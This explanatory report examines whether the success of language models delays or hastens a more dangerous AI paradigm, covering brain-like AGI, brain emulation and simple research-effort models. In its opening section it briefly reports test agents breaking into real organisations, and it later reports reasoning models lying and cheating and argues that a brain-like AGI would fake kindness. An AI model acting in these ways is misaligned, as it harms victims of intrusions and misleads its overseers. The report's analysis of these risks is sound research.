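# Whether a relatively safe AI paradigm delays or hastens a more dangerous successor

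## What the question asks, and which AI systems it is about

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. The best-known AI products of 2026, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on such models. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI think language models are less dangerous than the kind of AI that may replace them. If they are right, it matters whether the success of language models delays or hastens that replacement. Success could delay it because people and money that might have gone into the search for a new kind of AI go into chatbots instead. The same success could also hasten it, because it funds chips and research staff, and because language models can help with the search. People who expect a delay have some reason to welcome progress in language models, or at least not to oppose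 it, while those who expect the replacement to come sooner have a reason to want that progress slowed.

In this debate, a *paradigm* is a family of AI systems that share a basic learning method. The current paradigm consists of large language models and the agents built on them. A *successor* is a different paradigm that overtakes the current one in the capabilities that matter most, so a better language model does not count, and neither does a rival method that never catches up.

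An AI system is *relatively safe* if it is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a named alternative would be at equal capability. The comparison holds capability equal because a weak system is nearly always less dangerous than a strong one, whatever its design. A relatively safe system can still be dangerous. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

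### How developers make a language model and an agent

In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation a little more likely. The finished model produces text by outputting its predictions.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, emphasizes that last step in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) because it turns a prediction of what a person would write directly into the act of writing it, without any desire to imitate. People, by contrast, copy each other because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after an admired friend does, but may avoid it if someone they despise does it.

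The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training favours the kind they like, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. A newer method uses rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests.

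In June 2025, Byrnes attributed about 99% of a language model's competence to imitation, though he noted that this could change if developers scaled up training on verifiable rewards far enough. He illustrates the claim with a partly invented example in which a prompt asks for a difficult proof. A model with random weights might produce it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, one with human feedback added 1%, and one with verifiable rewards also added 30%. Pretraining, the imitation stage, accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in this improvement. The numbers are guesses, and pretraining's share depends heavily on the first one.

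An agent is a language model run in a loop by a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, which gives the model a goal and tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and this repeats until the model marks the task as complete. The loop doesn't change how the model learns, so agents belong to the same paradigm as chatbots. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the companion essay, uses "LLM" in the same broad sense, which includes images, tools, scaffolds and later training.

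Byrnes considers these systems relatively safe because they imitate human writing. People who are pleasant in writing are seldom plotting something, and a model that copies their writing copies that pattern too. Training on human feedback cannot improve the proportion of sincere to feigned niceness, since raters see the same words either way, but the proportion is favourable to begin with. Byrnes expects training on verifiable rewards to worsen it, because such training rewards success however the model achieves it. He points to reports from heavy users that recent "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than the previous generation did. His argument therefore applies better to language models as they were in mid-2025 than to what they may become. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also regards language-model agents as comparatively safe, mainly because people can read their intermediate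 steps.

### How far a new paradigm might depart from language models

People who say that AI needs "a new paradigm" can mean very different things. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), sorts the possibilities by placing discoveries on an evolutionary tree. Neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, date from the 1950s. The multi-layer perceptron, which stacks these units in layers, came in 1967, and modern deep learning began around 2010. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. Chatbots trained with human feedback followed in 2022, and models that reason in writing before they answer came in 2024. Any two current chatbots share a very recent common ancestor on this tree. It is useful to ask where a successor's branch would split from theirs.

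As Alexander reads him, Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of language models, thinks the field went wrong at the transformer or the language model and that the first human-level systems may still come from deep learning. Alexander reads Gary Marcus, another well-known critic, as expecting some combination of deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. A successor that branched off in 2017 could reuse much of today's hardware and know-how, while one that branched off in the 1960s might reuse much less. The second estimate is a guess, since chips built for one algorithm often run others.

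Alexander also turns the tree into a rough clock. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which a situation that has lasted some number of years will, at the median, last about as many again. His figures fit the simplest version of the rule. If *T* years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

*P*(wait > *t*) = *T* / (*T* + *t*).

There is then a 50% chance that the wait *t* is shorter than *T*, and a 25% chance that it is shorter than *T*/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median wait of nine years for an advance of that size and a 25% chance of one within three years. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a median wait of sixteen years for an advance of its size and a 25% chance of one within a little over five years. Alexander thinks the real wait is probably shorter, because the number of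 AI researchers has grown so fast.

This is a sensible way to reason from almost no information, and it refutes the idea that needing a new paradigm puts human-level AI comfortably far off. But each figure rests on a single interval, and the rule counts only elapsed years, so it can't show whether language models have lengthened or shortened the wait.

### Brain-like AGI

The most fully worked-out dangerous successor is Byrnes's "brain-like AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Byrnes uses it for an AI that can do what people and societies do unaided, such as start a company and see it through, or invent a science from nothing. He distinguishes such an AI more by its ability to work out what it does not know than by what it already knows. A brain-like AGI would do this using the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. *Foom & Doom 2* explains that the term does not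 mean a scanned copy of a particular brain or a network of artificial neurons that fire in spikes like real ones, and that such an AI need not have human drives.

Byrnes expects a form of model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning. The system learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of possible plans. The actor proposes plans, and the critic estimates how much reward each would bring. A reward function written by the programmers scores what actually happens, and the critic learns from the score. In people, he thinks, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function, so that food is good when one is hungry and pain is bad. *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* announces a revision of his introductory course, which also distinguishes broad learning systems from specific inborn reflexes throughout. The closest existing system he names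 is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, though he thinks the match is loose. On Alexander's tree, the branch would split off before 2017, because Byrnes expects a bigger change than the arrival of the transformer.

A brain-like AGI would learn from people without imitating them the way a language model does. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns what the man wants and where the queue leads, but won't want to join it unless they already like ice cream. Most people do pick up some of the man's desire, though, because they have inborn social drives. A brain-like AGI would have no such drives unless its programmers wrote them into the reward function, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that. He argues that by default it would learn what kindness looks like and what kindness gets people, then fake it for as long as that was useful.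 It would also keep learning while in use, so a system with decent motives could later reason its way to different ones. He does not think the problem is hopeless, because human brains produce compassion from some reward function, which suggests that a workable one exists. Finding it is a large part of his research.

His forecast of how suddenly this AI could arrive has three parts, all from *Foom & Doom 1*, and the first concerns computing power. He guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a home computer) would be enough both to train human-level AGI and to run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, based on about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple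 of weeks. On a single gaming GPU, it might take many months.

The second part is the research effort needed to get from a paradigm that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence. The paradigm is clearly relevant once it does impressive intellectual work that language models cannot do, and superintelligence is an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this step to take 0 to 30 person-years of further work. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario built on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. The third part is the calendar time for this step, which he puts at 0 to 2 years. At the low end, a single training run would cross both thresholds within about a week.

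None of these figures covers the time before the first threshold. Byrnes says that reaching it takes most of the work, and in 2025 he estimated that the new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. If he is right, any effect language models have on when the successor arrives must come mostly while it still looks like a minor research topic, because at most two years remain once it looks like more than that.

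He expects all this mainly because of the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across some 100 million similar units with about six layers each. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, unmodified, let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers do, and simulations of those theories remain toy models. He therefore concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm nobody has yet found.

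The argument from the cortex is strong evidence that a physical system can learn in this way on modest resources, and that language models are not the only possibility. The figure of 30 person-years needs further support. Byrnes compares the situation to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which started from nothing and took a long time to reach the level of a skilled human, but little time to go beyond it. He thinks language models improve quickly by drawing on human knowledge and then reach a limit, whereas a system that has developed human-level understanding on its own can keep improving. If developers did get stuck, he adds, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the brain's remaining tricks. In his view, slow progress would require some bottleneck that lets the system look impressive but keeps it below superintelligence for years, and he cannot think of one.

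### What critics doubt

Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* proposed several replies, the most developed of which came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that a poor version of a technology normally precedes a good one. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a far larger cluster would train a less efficient version that could automate big parts of AI research. He also denies that a simple core idea implies quick development. A 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of work. By his estimate, AlphaZero needed roughly 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play, so it supports Byrnes less than it seems to. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would take its AI from unimpressive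 to superintelligent in under two weeks, ahead of any better-resourced group.

A related objection is that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty such innovations, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI and then labour over the rest. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the parts would do nothing that language models cannot already do, and so would not yet count as impressive. The reply is consistent, but it makes his estimate depend heavily on what he counts as impressive. As language models improve, a rival must achieve more before it looks relevant, which leaves less work to do afterwards, so part of the suddenness he predicts would come from using language models as the standard.

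Another objection was that a gaming card has too little memory. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, and a model with as many parameters would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. Even if one trillion parameters were enough, stored at a quarter of a byte each, they would take up 250 gigabytes, while a leading consumer card has 32. The commenter who made this estimate called the match between connections and parameters very rough, and nobody knows how many parameters correspond to one connection. The 250-gigabyte model would fit across ten data-centre chips, which is the equipment Byrnes actually expects people to use, but the 100-terabyte model would not.

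Several commenters think the cortex may do roughly what a transformer does, in which case AGI could be a language model with extra parts. Greenblatt expects developers to combine any new method with imitation because the combination would produce useful results sooner. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. If the combination did work, the move to the successor would be more gradual, and the successor might keep some of the safety that Byrnes credits to imitation.

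### The two premises

The question of timing assumes that language models are relatively safe and that a more dangerous paradigm will follow them. Many people in the field reject one or the other assumption. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, which would leave no successor to delay. Some of them also expect future language models to acquire the traits he fears in brain-like AGI. One commenter objected instead that the next paradigm could be any of many designs, some safer than others, and that an AI that really resembled the brain might be altruistic for the same reasons some people are. Byrnes replied that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make it altruistic, though that could change.

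The timing question is whether the success of language models delays or hastens the successor's arrival, assuming both premises are true. Most of the evidence about money, chips and research effort is relevant to that question whether or not they are. If the successor turned out to be safer than language models, a finding that language models delay it would still hold, but the delay would count against them.

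## What counts as delaying or hastening a successor

Language models delay a successor if it arrives later than it would have without their success. Nobody can observe when it would have arrived, and that date depends on what we imagine would have happened instead. This imagined course of events is the *baseline*. Two people can agree on every fact about money, chips and research and still disagree about delay because they assume different baselines.

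### Three possible baselines

The simplest baseline is a world where training on text stopped producing better models around 2019, however large the network, and chatbots remained a curiosity. Researchers would not have rushed into language models, but there would also have been no boom in chips and no AI coding assistants. This comparison includes everything the paradigm has changed. Its weakness is that it alters a fact about nature that no company or government could have changed. If predicting text did not lead to competence, other routes to intelligence might also be harder or easier than they are.

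A more modest baseline assumes that language models arrived some years later than they did. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an alternative history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that people learned about them only in 2025. But it also changes much else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, never talks to the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. Fewer people would probably look for AGI by any route in such a world, so the successor's date would move for reasons unrelated to language models. A useful baseline therefore has to specify why language models came late and change as little else as possible. Even then, chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so late language models would have started with better hardware and might have advanced faster. This is an example of an *overhang*, unused potential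 that allows a sudden jump.

The remaining possibility is that, without language models, a different approach would have led the field. DeepMind's game-playing programs were among the most admired AI systems of the 2010s, and the boom might have formed around them. If the leading approach would have been the dangerous one, the success of language models has delayed it. If it would have been harmless and equally profitable, it would also have drawn people away from the dangerous approach, so language models would have caused little delay.

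### The whole paradigm and one more lab

All three comparisons concern the total effect of the paradigm's success. Someone deciding whether to join or fund a language-model company needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference one more lab or dollar makes while everyone else carries on. One more lab can hasten the successor even if the paradigm as a whole delays it, or the reverse.

Language models as a whole could hasten the successor even if one more language-model lab slightly delays it. Suppose that 500 of a field's 10,000 researchers work on alternatives to language models, and a new language-model lab hires 100 people, including ten of the 500. Research on alternatives loses 2% of its staff. The lab makes up for this only if it makes the remaining 490 about 2% more productive, through tools or funding that would not otherwise have existed. If a competitor would have released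 an equally good coding assistant a month later, the lab has given those researchers only one extra month of using such a tool.

People disagree about the marginal effect of even a single product. In a 2023 discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay about reinforcement learning from human feedback, one participant estimated that ChatGPT's release had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He argued that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The reply was that ChatGPT had exposed a gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do, and that this gap would have closed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out less than four months later. If that is right, ChatGPT only brought the investment forward by some months. That is a much smaller effect, though it may still mean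 that the race ends some months earlier.

### The date of discovery and the date of danger

"Arrival" is also ambiguous. It could mean the day researchers first have a method that works, or the day someone can run a system capable of causing a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *differential technological development* for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and his two definitions differ on this point. In 2002 he wrote of slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, and in 2019 their "development" (both quoted in Nielsen 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Nielsen's own example of a delay is nuclear power. Opponents won no general ban, but they plausibly made some kinds of reactor so expensive that nobody developed them. Language models could similarly delay a rival by making researchers and chips more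 expensive.

The success of language models might delay the discovery of a more dangerous successor and still make the danger arrive sooner. Suppose it delays discovery by two years, but a larger stock of chips and engineers cuts the time from discovery to danger from three years to six months. The danger then arrives half a year sooner, and people have six months to study the new method instead of three years.

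How much extra chips affect when the danger begins depends on the successor. If brain-like AGI needs as few chips and as little further work as Byrnes expects, it will become dangerous soon after it is discovered, and extra chips can't shorten that interval much. If Greenblatt is right that a less efficient version would come first, the number of chips in the world matters more.

### A simple model

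The model below is this report's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A successor arrives when the research effort accumulated towards it reaches a threshold, *K*. The effort in any one year is

effort = field size × share spent on alternatives × boost.

Yearly effort on the successor is the product of field size, share and boost. Field size is the amount of people and money in AI research, the share is the fraction devoted to the successor, and the boost is the multiplier from better tools, AI assistance and computing power. Success in language models raises the field size and the boost but lowers the share. Effort therefore increases if field size times boost grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. If the field grows tenfold while the share falls from 20% to 2%, effort is unchanged before any boost, and any increase in the boost raises it.

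Let baseline effort be 1 unit a year. With language models, it is 0.5 units a year for five years, because people leave alternative research before the new tools are much use, and 3 units a year after that. A successor that needs 2 units would have arrived in year 2 and now arrives in year 4. A successor that needs 20 units comes forward from year 20 to about year 10.8, since the first five years supply 2.5 units and the other 17.5 accumulate at 3 a year. The two dates are equal when

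*K* = 5 + (*K* − 2.5)/3,

which gives *K* = 6.25. Success delays any successor that needs less effort than this and hastens any that needs more. The delay is never longer than two and a half years, while the gain in speed has no upper limit. That asymmetry comes from holding baseline effort at 1 unit forever, and it would shrink if something else eventually made the field grow.

Whether a successor counts as delayed or hastened depends heavily on the baseline, as the same numbers show. In the table, "three years later" means 1 unit a year for three years, followed by the same pattern of 0.5 and then 3. In the last column, the dangerous approach leads from the start and receives 3 units a year.

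| Effort needed | Language models succeed | They never work | They succeed three years later | The dangerous approach leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | year 4.0 | year 2.0 | year 2.0 | year 0.7 |
| 5 units | year 5.8 | year 5.0 | year 7.0 | year 1.7 |
| 20 units | year 10.8 | year 20.0 | year 12.8 | year 6.7 |

Language models delay a successor that needs 5 units by ten months compared with a world where they never worked, but hasten it by fourteen months compared with a world where they came three years later. They hasten a successor that needs 20 units by about nine years on the first comparison and by two on the second. Compared with a world where the dangerous approach led instead, they delay the successor in every row.

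The comparison with a later arrival is the most useful for anyone hoping to influence events, because companies and governments can speed up or slow down language models but can't make text prediction fail. Past delay is also irrelevant to a decision made today. In the example, somebody in year five can't change the lean years, and from then on language models' continued success only adds to the effort going into the successor. Whether the real world has reached that stage depends on how much the share, the field size and the boost have each changed.

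### Diminishing returns to research

Economists have used similar models for decades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine human researchers, AI researchers and chips for experiments into one measure of research effort, which drives improvements in algorithms. Their starting point is a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain that economists have since applied it to particular technologies such as computer hardware and crops. With slightly different letters from theirs, it is

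growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*ᵖ ÷ *A*ᵝ.

*A* is the level of the technology, *I* is research input and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how much extra progress comes from having more researchers work at the same time. If *p* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if it is less than 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the technology advances.

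This law leads directly to a threshold like *K*. Rearranging it and adding up over time shows that a technology rises from level *A*₀ to level *A*₁ once the accumulated total of *I*ᵖ reaches

*K* = (*A*₁ᵝ − *A*₀ᵝ) ÷ (*βθ*).

When *p* equals 1, this is the simple model. Ideas getting harder to find therefore makes *K* larger but doesn't undermine the model.

It may make *K* much larger. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The paper finds that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields, for the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms examined.

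A successor paradigm is a new line of technology, however, and new lines might restore the research productivity that old ones lose. Bloom and his co-authors considered this possibility. If steam power, electricity and semiconductors had each restored research productivity, it would have held up across the economy as a whole. Instead, American research effort rose by a factor of 23 after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. One young field could still produce a discovery with little research, but these figures count against assuming that a new paradigm will be easy to find simply because it is new.

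*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Bloom's estimate of *β* for the whole economy as 3.1, assuming no duplication of work. At that value, each doubling of the technology takes about 8.6 times as much accumulated effort as the doubling before. Nobody has measured *β* for the search for a new AI paradigm. If it is nearly as high, people who disagree modestly about how far away the successor is, in terms of ideas, will disagree hugely about *K*, which determines whether language models delay or hasten the successor.

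### Duplicated work

When a field adds researchers, progress usually increases less than proportionally, because they try the same things. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Erdil and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis that found a fairly strong effect. The effect is hard to measure because a field that slows down as it grows may be duplicating work or running out of easy ideas.

Duplication reduces both the delay and the haste in the worked example. Suppose progress grows only with the square root of effort, so that *p* is 0.5. Halving the effort cuts progress by 29% instead of 50%, and tripling it raises progress by 73% instead of 200%. The successor that needs 2 units arrives in year 2.8 rather than year 4, and the one that needs 20 units arrives in year 14.5 rather than year 10.8. The crossover moves only from 6.25 to 7. With this much duplication, the pace of alternative research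 changes by a smaller proportion than the number of people working on it, both when researchers leave and when newcomers arrive later.

### Discoveries that don't follow effort

A harder problem is that measured research effort often predicts progress badly. Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure of research input should at least fit the historical record better than the assumption that research input has no effect. They report that often no available measure passes this test. It is more likely that economists seldom know whose work to count than that research is useless.

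Bloom's team, for example, wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they could not work out which research to count. The same difficulty arises with Stockfish, an open-source chess program that improved steadily for years and then leapt ahead in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A count of people working on chess programs would have missed most of the research behind that leap. Similarly, some of the work that leads to a successor may be going on now inside language-model companies, under another name. The "share spent on alternatives" would then understate the effort, and the model would understate how much language models hasten the successor.

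The discovery may also depend on a single insight. The model can represent this by giving each unit of effort the same small chance of producing the insight, which makes *K* random. If *K* averages 20 units, there is still a 27% chance that it falls below 6.25, in which case the success of language models delays the discovery. Even someone who knows exactly how hard the problem is on average can then give only a probability that the effect is a delay. If only a handful of unusual people could have the insight, the effect depends on whether those people went to work on chatbots much more than on total effort.

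### When money and chips cannot replace people

The model multiplies field size, share and boost together, so a gain in one can always make up for a loss in another. Real inputs may not work like that. Suppose research on alternatives spends equal amounts on people and chips, then loses half its people but gets ten times as many chips. If chips can fully replace people, effort rises to 5.25 times its old level. If they can replace people only partly, as the standard Cobb–Douglas formula assumes, it rises to 2.2 times. If every experiment needs a fixed number of each, effort falls by half, because the remaining researchers can't use the extra chips. The same change in resources hastens the successor in the first two cases and delays it in the third.

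The evidence doesn't settle which case is realistic. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can swap computing power for research labour. The two were strong substitutes in their main model, but could hardly replace each other in an alternative model that allowed for the growing cost of experiments at the largest scale. A successor like the one Byrnes expects would need few chips, so the scarce input is probably people with the right ideas, and a glut of chips would not make up for losing them.

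AI assistance has its own version of this problem. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare ideas to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach every apple, but AI agents can only reach those up to a certain height. If agents can reach a fraction *h* of the ideas, the fraction left undiscovered is

*h* × exp(−*H* − *G*) + (1 − *h*) × exp(−*H*),

where *H* is the search effort of people and *G* that of agents, each adjusted for speed. If *h* is 70% and no people take part, an unlimited number of agents still leaves 30% of the ideas undiscovered. A second agent mostly searches where the first has already been, so two agents are worth less than two people even if one agent is worth one person. Each stronger generation of agents reaches higher, which gives a burst of progress followed by another slowdown.

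Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at improving a design they already have and worse at finding a distant one. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with making a model run faster, and less with new architectures. A new paradigm is a distant design and hard to check, so the boost to language-model research could be large while the boost to research on the successor stays close to 1. Two of the economists behind the larger model wrote in a note for METR (2026) that its most uncertain link is how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress. They were referring to AI research in general, and the effect of language models on research into a different paradigm is even harder to estimate.

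## Brain emulation and neuromorphic AI, the earlier form of the question

Researchers asked a similar question about brain emulation before language models were capable enough to prompt it. Whole brain emulation means running a copy of a particular person's brain in software. In the version Nick Bostrom describes in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons and combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a supercomputer would run the result. If the copy were accurate enough, the digital mind would keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality.

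Some people saw brain emulation as a safer route to superintelligence than AI designed from scratch, because a copied person would at least start with human motives. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that attempting emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without copying it closely enough to be an emulation. Byrnes's brain-like AGI also fits this description. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI would probably be less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch.

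### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The case for developing brain emulation first applies Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In *Superintelligence*, he gives most weight to technologies that raise or reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.

Scientists often object that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone uses the same argument against an increase in funding. He is willing to grant that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Even so, policy can affect when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. Sandberg gives vaccines as an example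 in *Differential Technology Development*. There was no strong reason for them to come later than long sea voyages, and if they had come earlier, they would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

Bostrom's own example is nanotechnology. Superintelligence would reduce the risks of advanced nanotechnology, but not the other way around. A world that develops nanotechnology first therefore faces both dangers in turn, while one that develops superintelligence first faces only the danger from superintelligence.

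It is often hard to tell which technologies are beneficial. Nielsen notes that a device connecting brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or might help companies and governments control people. He has heard well-informed people call such devices obviously defensive, and others call them obviously offensive. Emulation is at least as hard to classify, because its safety depends on both its own properties and what people build while developing it.

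### Whether emulations would be safer

Bostrom considers three reasons to think brain emulation would be safer than AI designed from scratch, and doubts them all. One is that people know the strengths and weaknesses of human minds, so an emulation's abilities should be easier to predict. But nobody knows how such a mind would respond to changes meant to make it more intelligent, and careful programmers might design an AI to be understandable from the start. Another is that an emulation might inherit human motives, but this could require a very accurate copy, and even a virtuous person might behave differently if offered superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world.

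The remaining reason is that the rise from human-level to superhuman intelligence might be slower. Emulations would use computing power less efficiently than AI, so they would have less spare hardware to exploit. *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a post for an online reading group on the book, disputes this, giving an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. A nearly complete copy of a brain might be almost useless, while a complete one could do a person's job.

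Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He argues that small errors in an emulation might do little harm because brains tolerate small disturbances, and that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies. He adds that the first emulation would join about seven billion people of similar intelligence, none of whom has taken over the world. This last argument holds only if emulations are few and run at about human speed, but Eth expects them to think much faster than people.

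### How the project could go wrong

Bostrom calls the main problem a *technology coupling*. Two technologies are coupled if developing one has "a robust tendency to lead to the development of the other". The first may be a necessary step towards the second, or the second may be such an obvious application of the first that people will not resist it. Speeding up a good technology is a mistake if that technology requires developing a very dangerous one first, or would immediately lead to one.

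Emulation does not require neuromorphic AI. Researchers would have to model small parts of the brain, such as the different kinds of neuron, but they would not need to know how those parts together produce thought. But along the way they would collect a great deal of anatomical data and improve their models of cortical networks. Bostrom thought this work had a good chance of making neuromorphic AI possible before a full emulation. AI researchers had often borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour, taking artificial neurons from neuroanatomy and reinforcement learning from behaviourist psychology. Through further study, they might discover how the brain stores structured information, or whether the cortex has a standard processing unit and how such units learn.

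In the book he called the strength of this coupling debatable. The Conversation article is more definite, predicting that emulation projects would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a distorted copy of a human mind.

Bostrom had two reasons for thinking neuromorphic AI especially dangerous. First, people who build a mind from scratch usually have to understand how it works, whereas people who copy pieces of a brain may not. Second, although emulation also involves copying without understanding, an emulation might come with human motives, which neuromorphic AI would lack by default. He meant his ranking as an average, and allowed that some designs made from scratch would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones.

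The argument about understanding has weakened since 2014. Developers of language models did not copy the brain in any detail, yet they too built competent systems without deeply understanding how those systems work. Bostrom had objected to methods based on brute computing power for this reason. If AI "from scratch" turns out to mean training a huge network, neuromorphic AI loses much of its disadvantage in understanding. This does not affect the argument about motives.

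### The second transition

Even if emulation arrived first and caused no disaster, people could still build AI, which Bostrom expected to become more powerful because the design of the human brain would not constrain it. Mature AI would make emulations obsolete, except as a way of preserving individual minds, but not the reverse. Reaching AI through emulation would therefore involve two dangerous transitions instead of one. The same reasoning led him to prefer that superintelligence arrive before nanotechnology.

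Emulations might make the later transition to AI safer. They would be fast and numerous, and perhaps cleverer than most people, so the gap between an AI and the minds trying to control it would be smaller. They could also work on the control problem, the problem of making sure a superintelligent AI does what its makers intend. Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead over its nearest rival, whose emulations run 100,000 times faster than a human brain. If they were cooperative and patient enough, they could spend 50,000 years of thinking time on safety before the rival caught up. He concludes that AI would probably be less risky after emulation than before it, but that the total risk of the two transitions might be higher or lower than the risk of going straight to AI.

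Eth thinks the total risk would be lower. He places most of the danger in the move to AI, which he thinks a team of fast, intelligent and ethical emulations would handle better than biological people could. They could also give far more feedback to an AI learning human values from examples. He draws on *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book predicting what a society of emulations would be like. Hanson expects most emulations to be more rational, less prone to mistakes and probably better coordinated than people today. But he also expects fierce economic competition, which Eth concedes would favour profitable workers over ethical ones and might drive firms to neglect safety in a race to build AI.

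Emulations' speed would help them build AI as well as make it safe. Eth accepts that emulations might work towards other kinds of AI, and that their existence might make neuromorphic AI easier to develop. A relatively safe technology could therefore hasten a more dangerous successor and still improve the chances of surviving it.

### When promoting emulation would be worthwhile

Bostrom thought a push for emulation would be most attractive to someone who accepted all of the following:

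- people are very unlikely to solve the control problem for AI by themselves;
- neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world with several competing superintelligent powers are not too worrying;
- emulation and AI would arrive at nearly the same time if nobody intervened;
- superintelligence should come neither very early nor very late.

Speeding up brain emulation can change whether it arrives before AI only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. If emulation were going to arrive first anyway, speeding it up would leave less time to prepare. Bostrom judged in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away because it needed so much laborious groundwork. Speeding it up would therefore matter mainly if AI also took a long time.

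These conditions assume that future people count as much as present ones. Bostrom adds that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want emulation and AI soon, since almost all of those people will otherwise die within a century.

Some invented figures illustrate how the risks combine. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Developing emulation carries a 10% risk, and AI after emulation carries a 20% risk because the emulations help to control it. The total risk of the route through emulation is

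10% + 90% × 20% = 28%,

which is slightly better than 30%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the emulation project yields neuromorphic AI instead, and that neuromorphic AI carries a 50% risk. The total becomes

70% × 28% + 30% × 50% = 34.6%,

and the world would have done better to go straight to AI. If *q* is the chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead, the total is 28% + *q* × 22%. The plan stops paying once *q* passes 2/22, or about 9%.

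The threshold is low because success reduces the risk by only two percentage points, while neuromorphic AI raises it by twenty. The threshold applies only when the project changes what arrives first. If AI from scratch arrives first regardless, the risk is 30% with or without the project.

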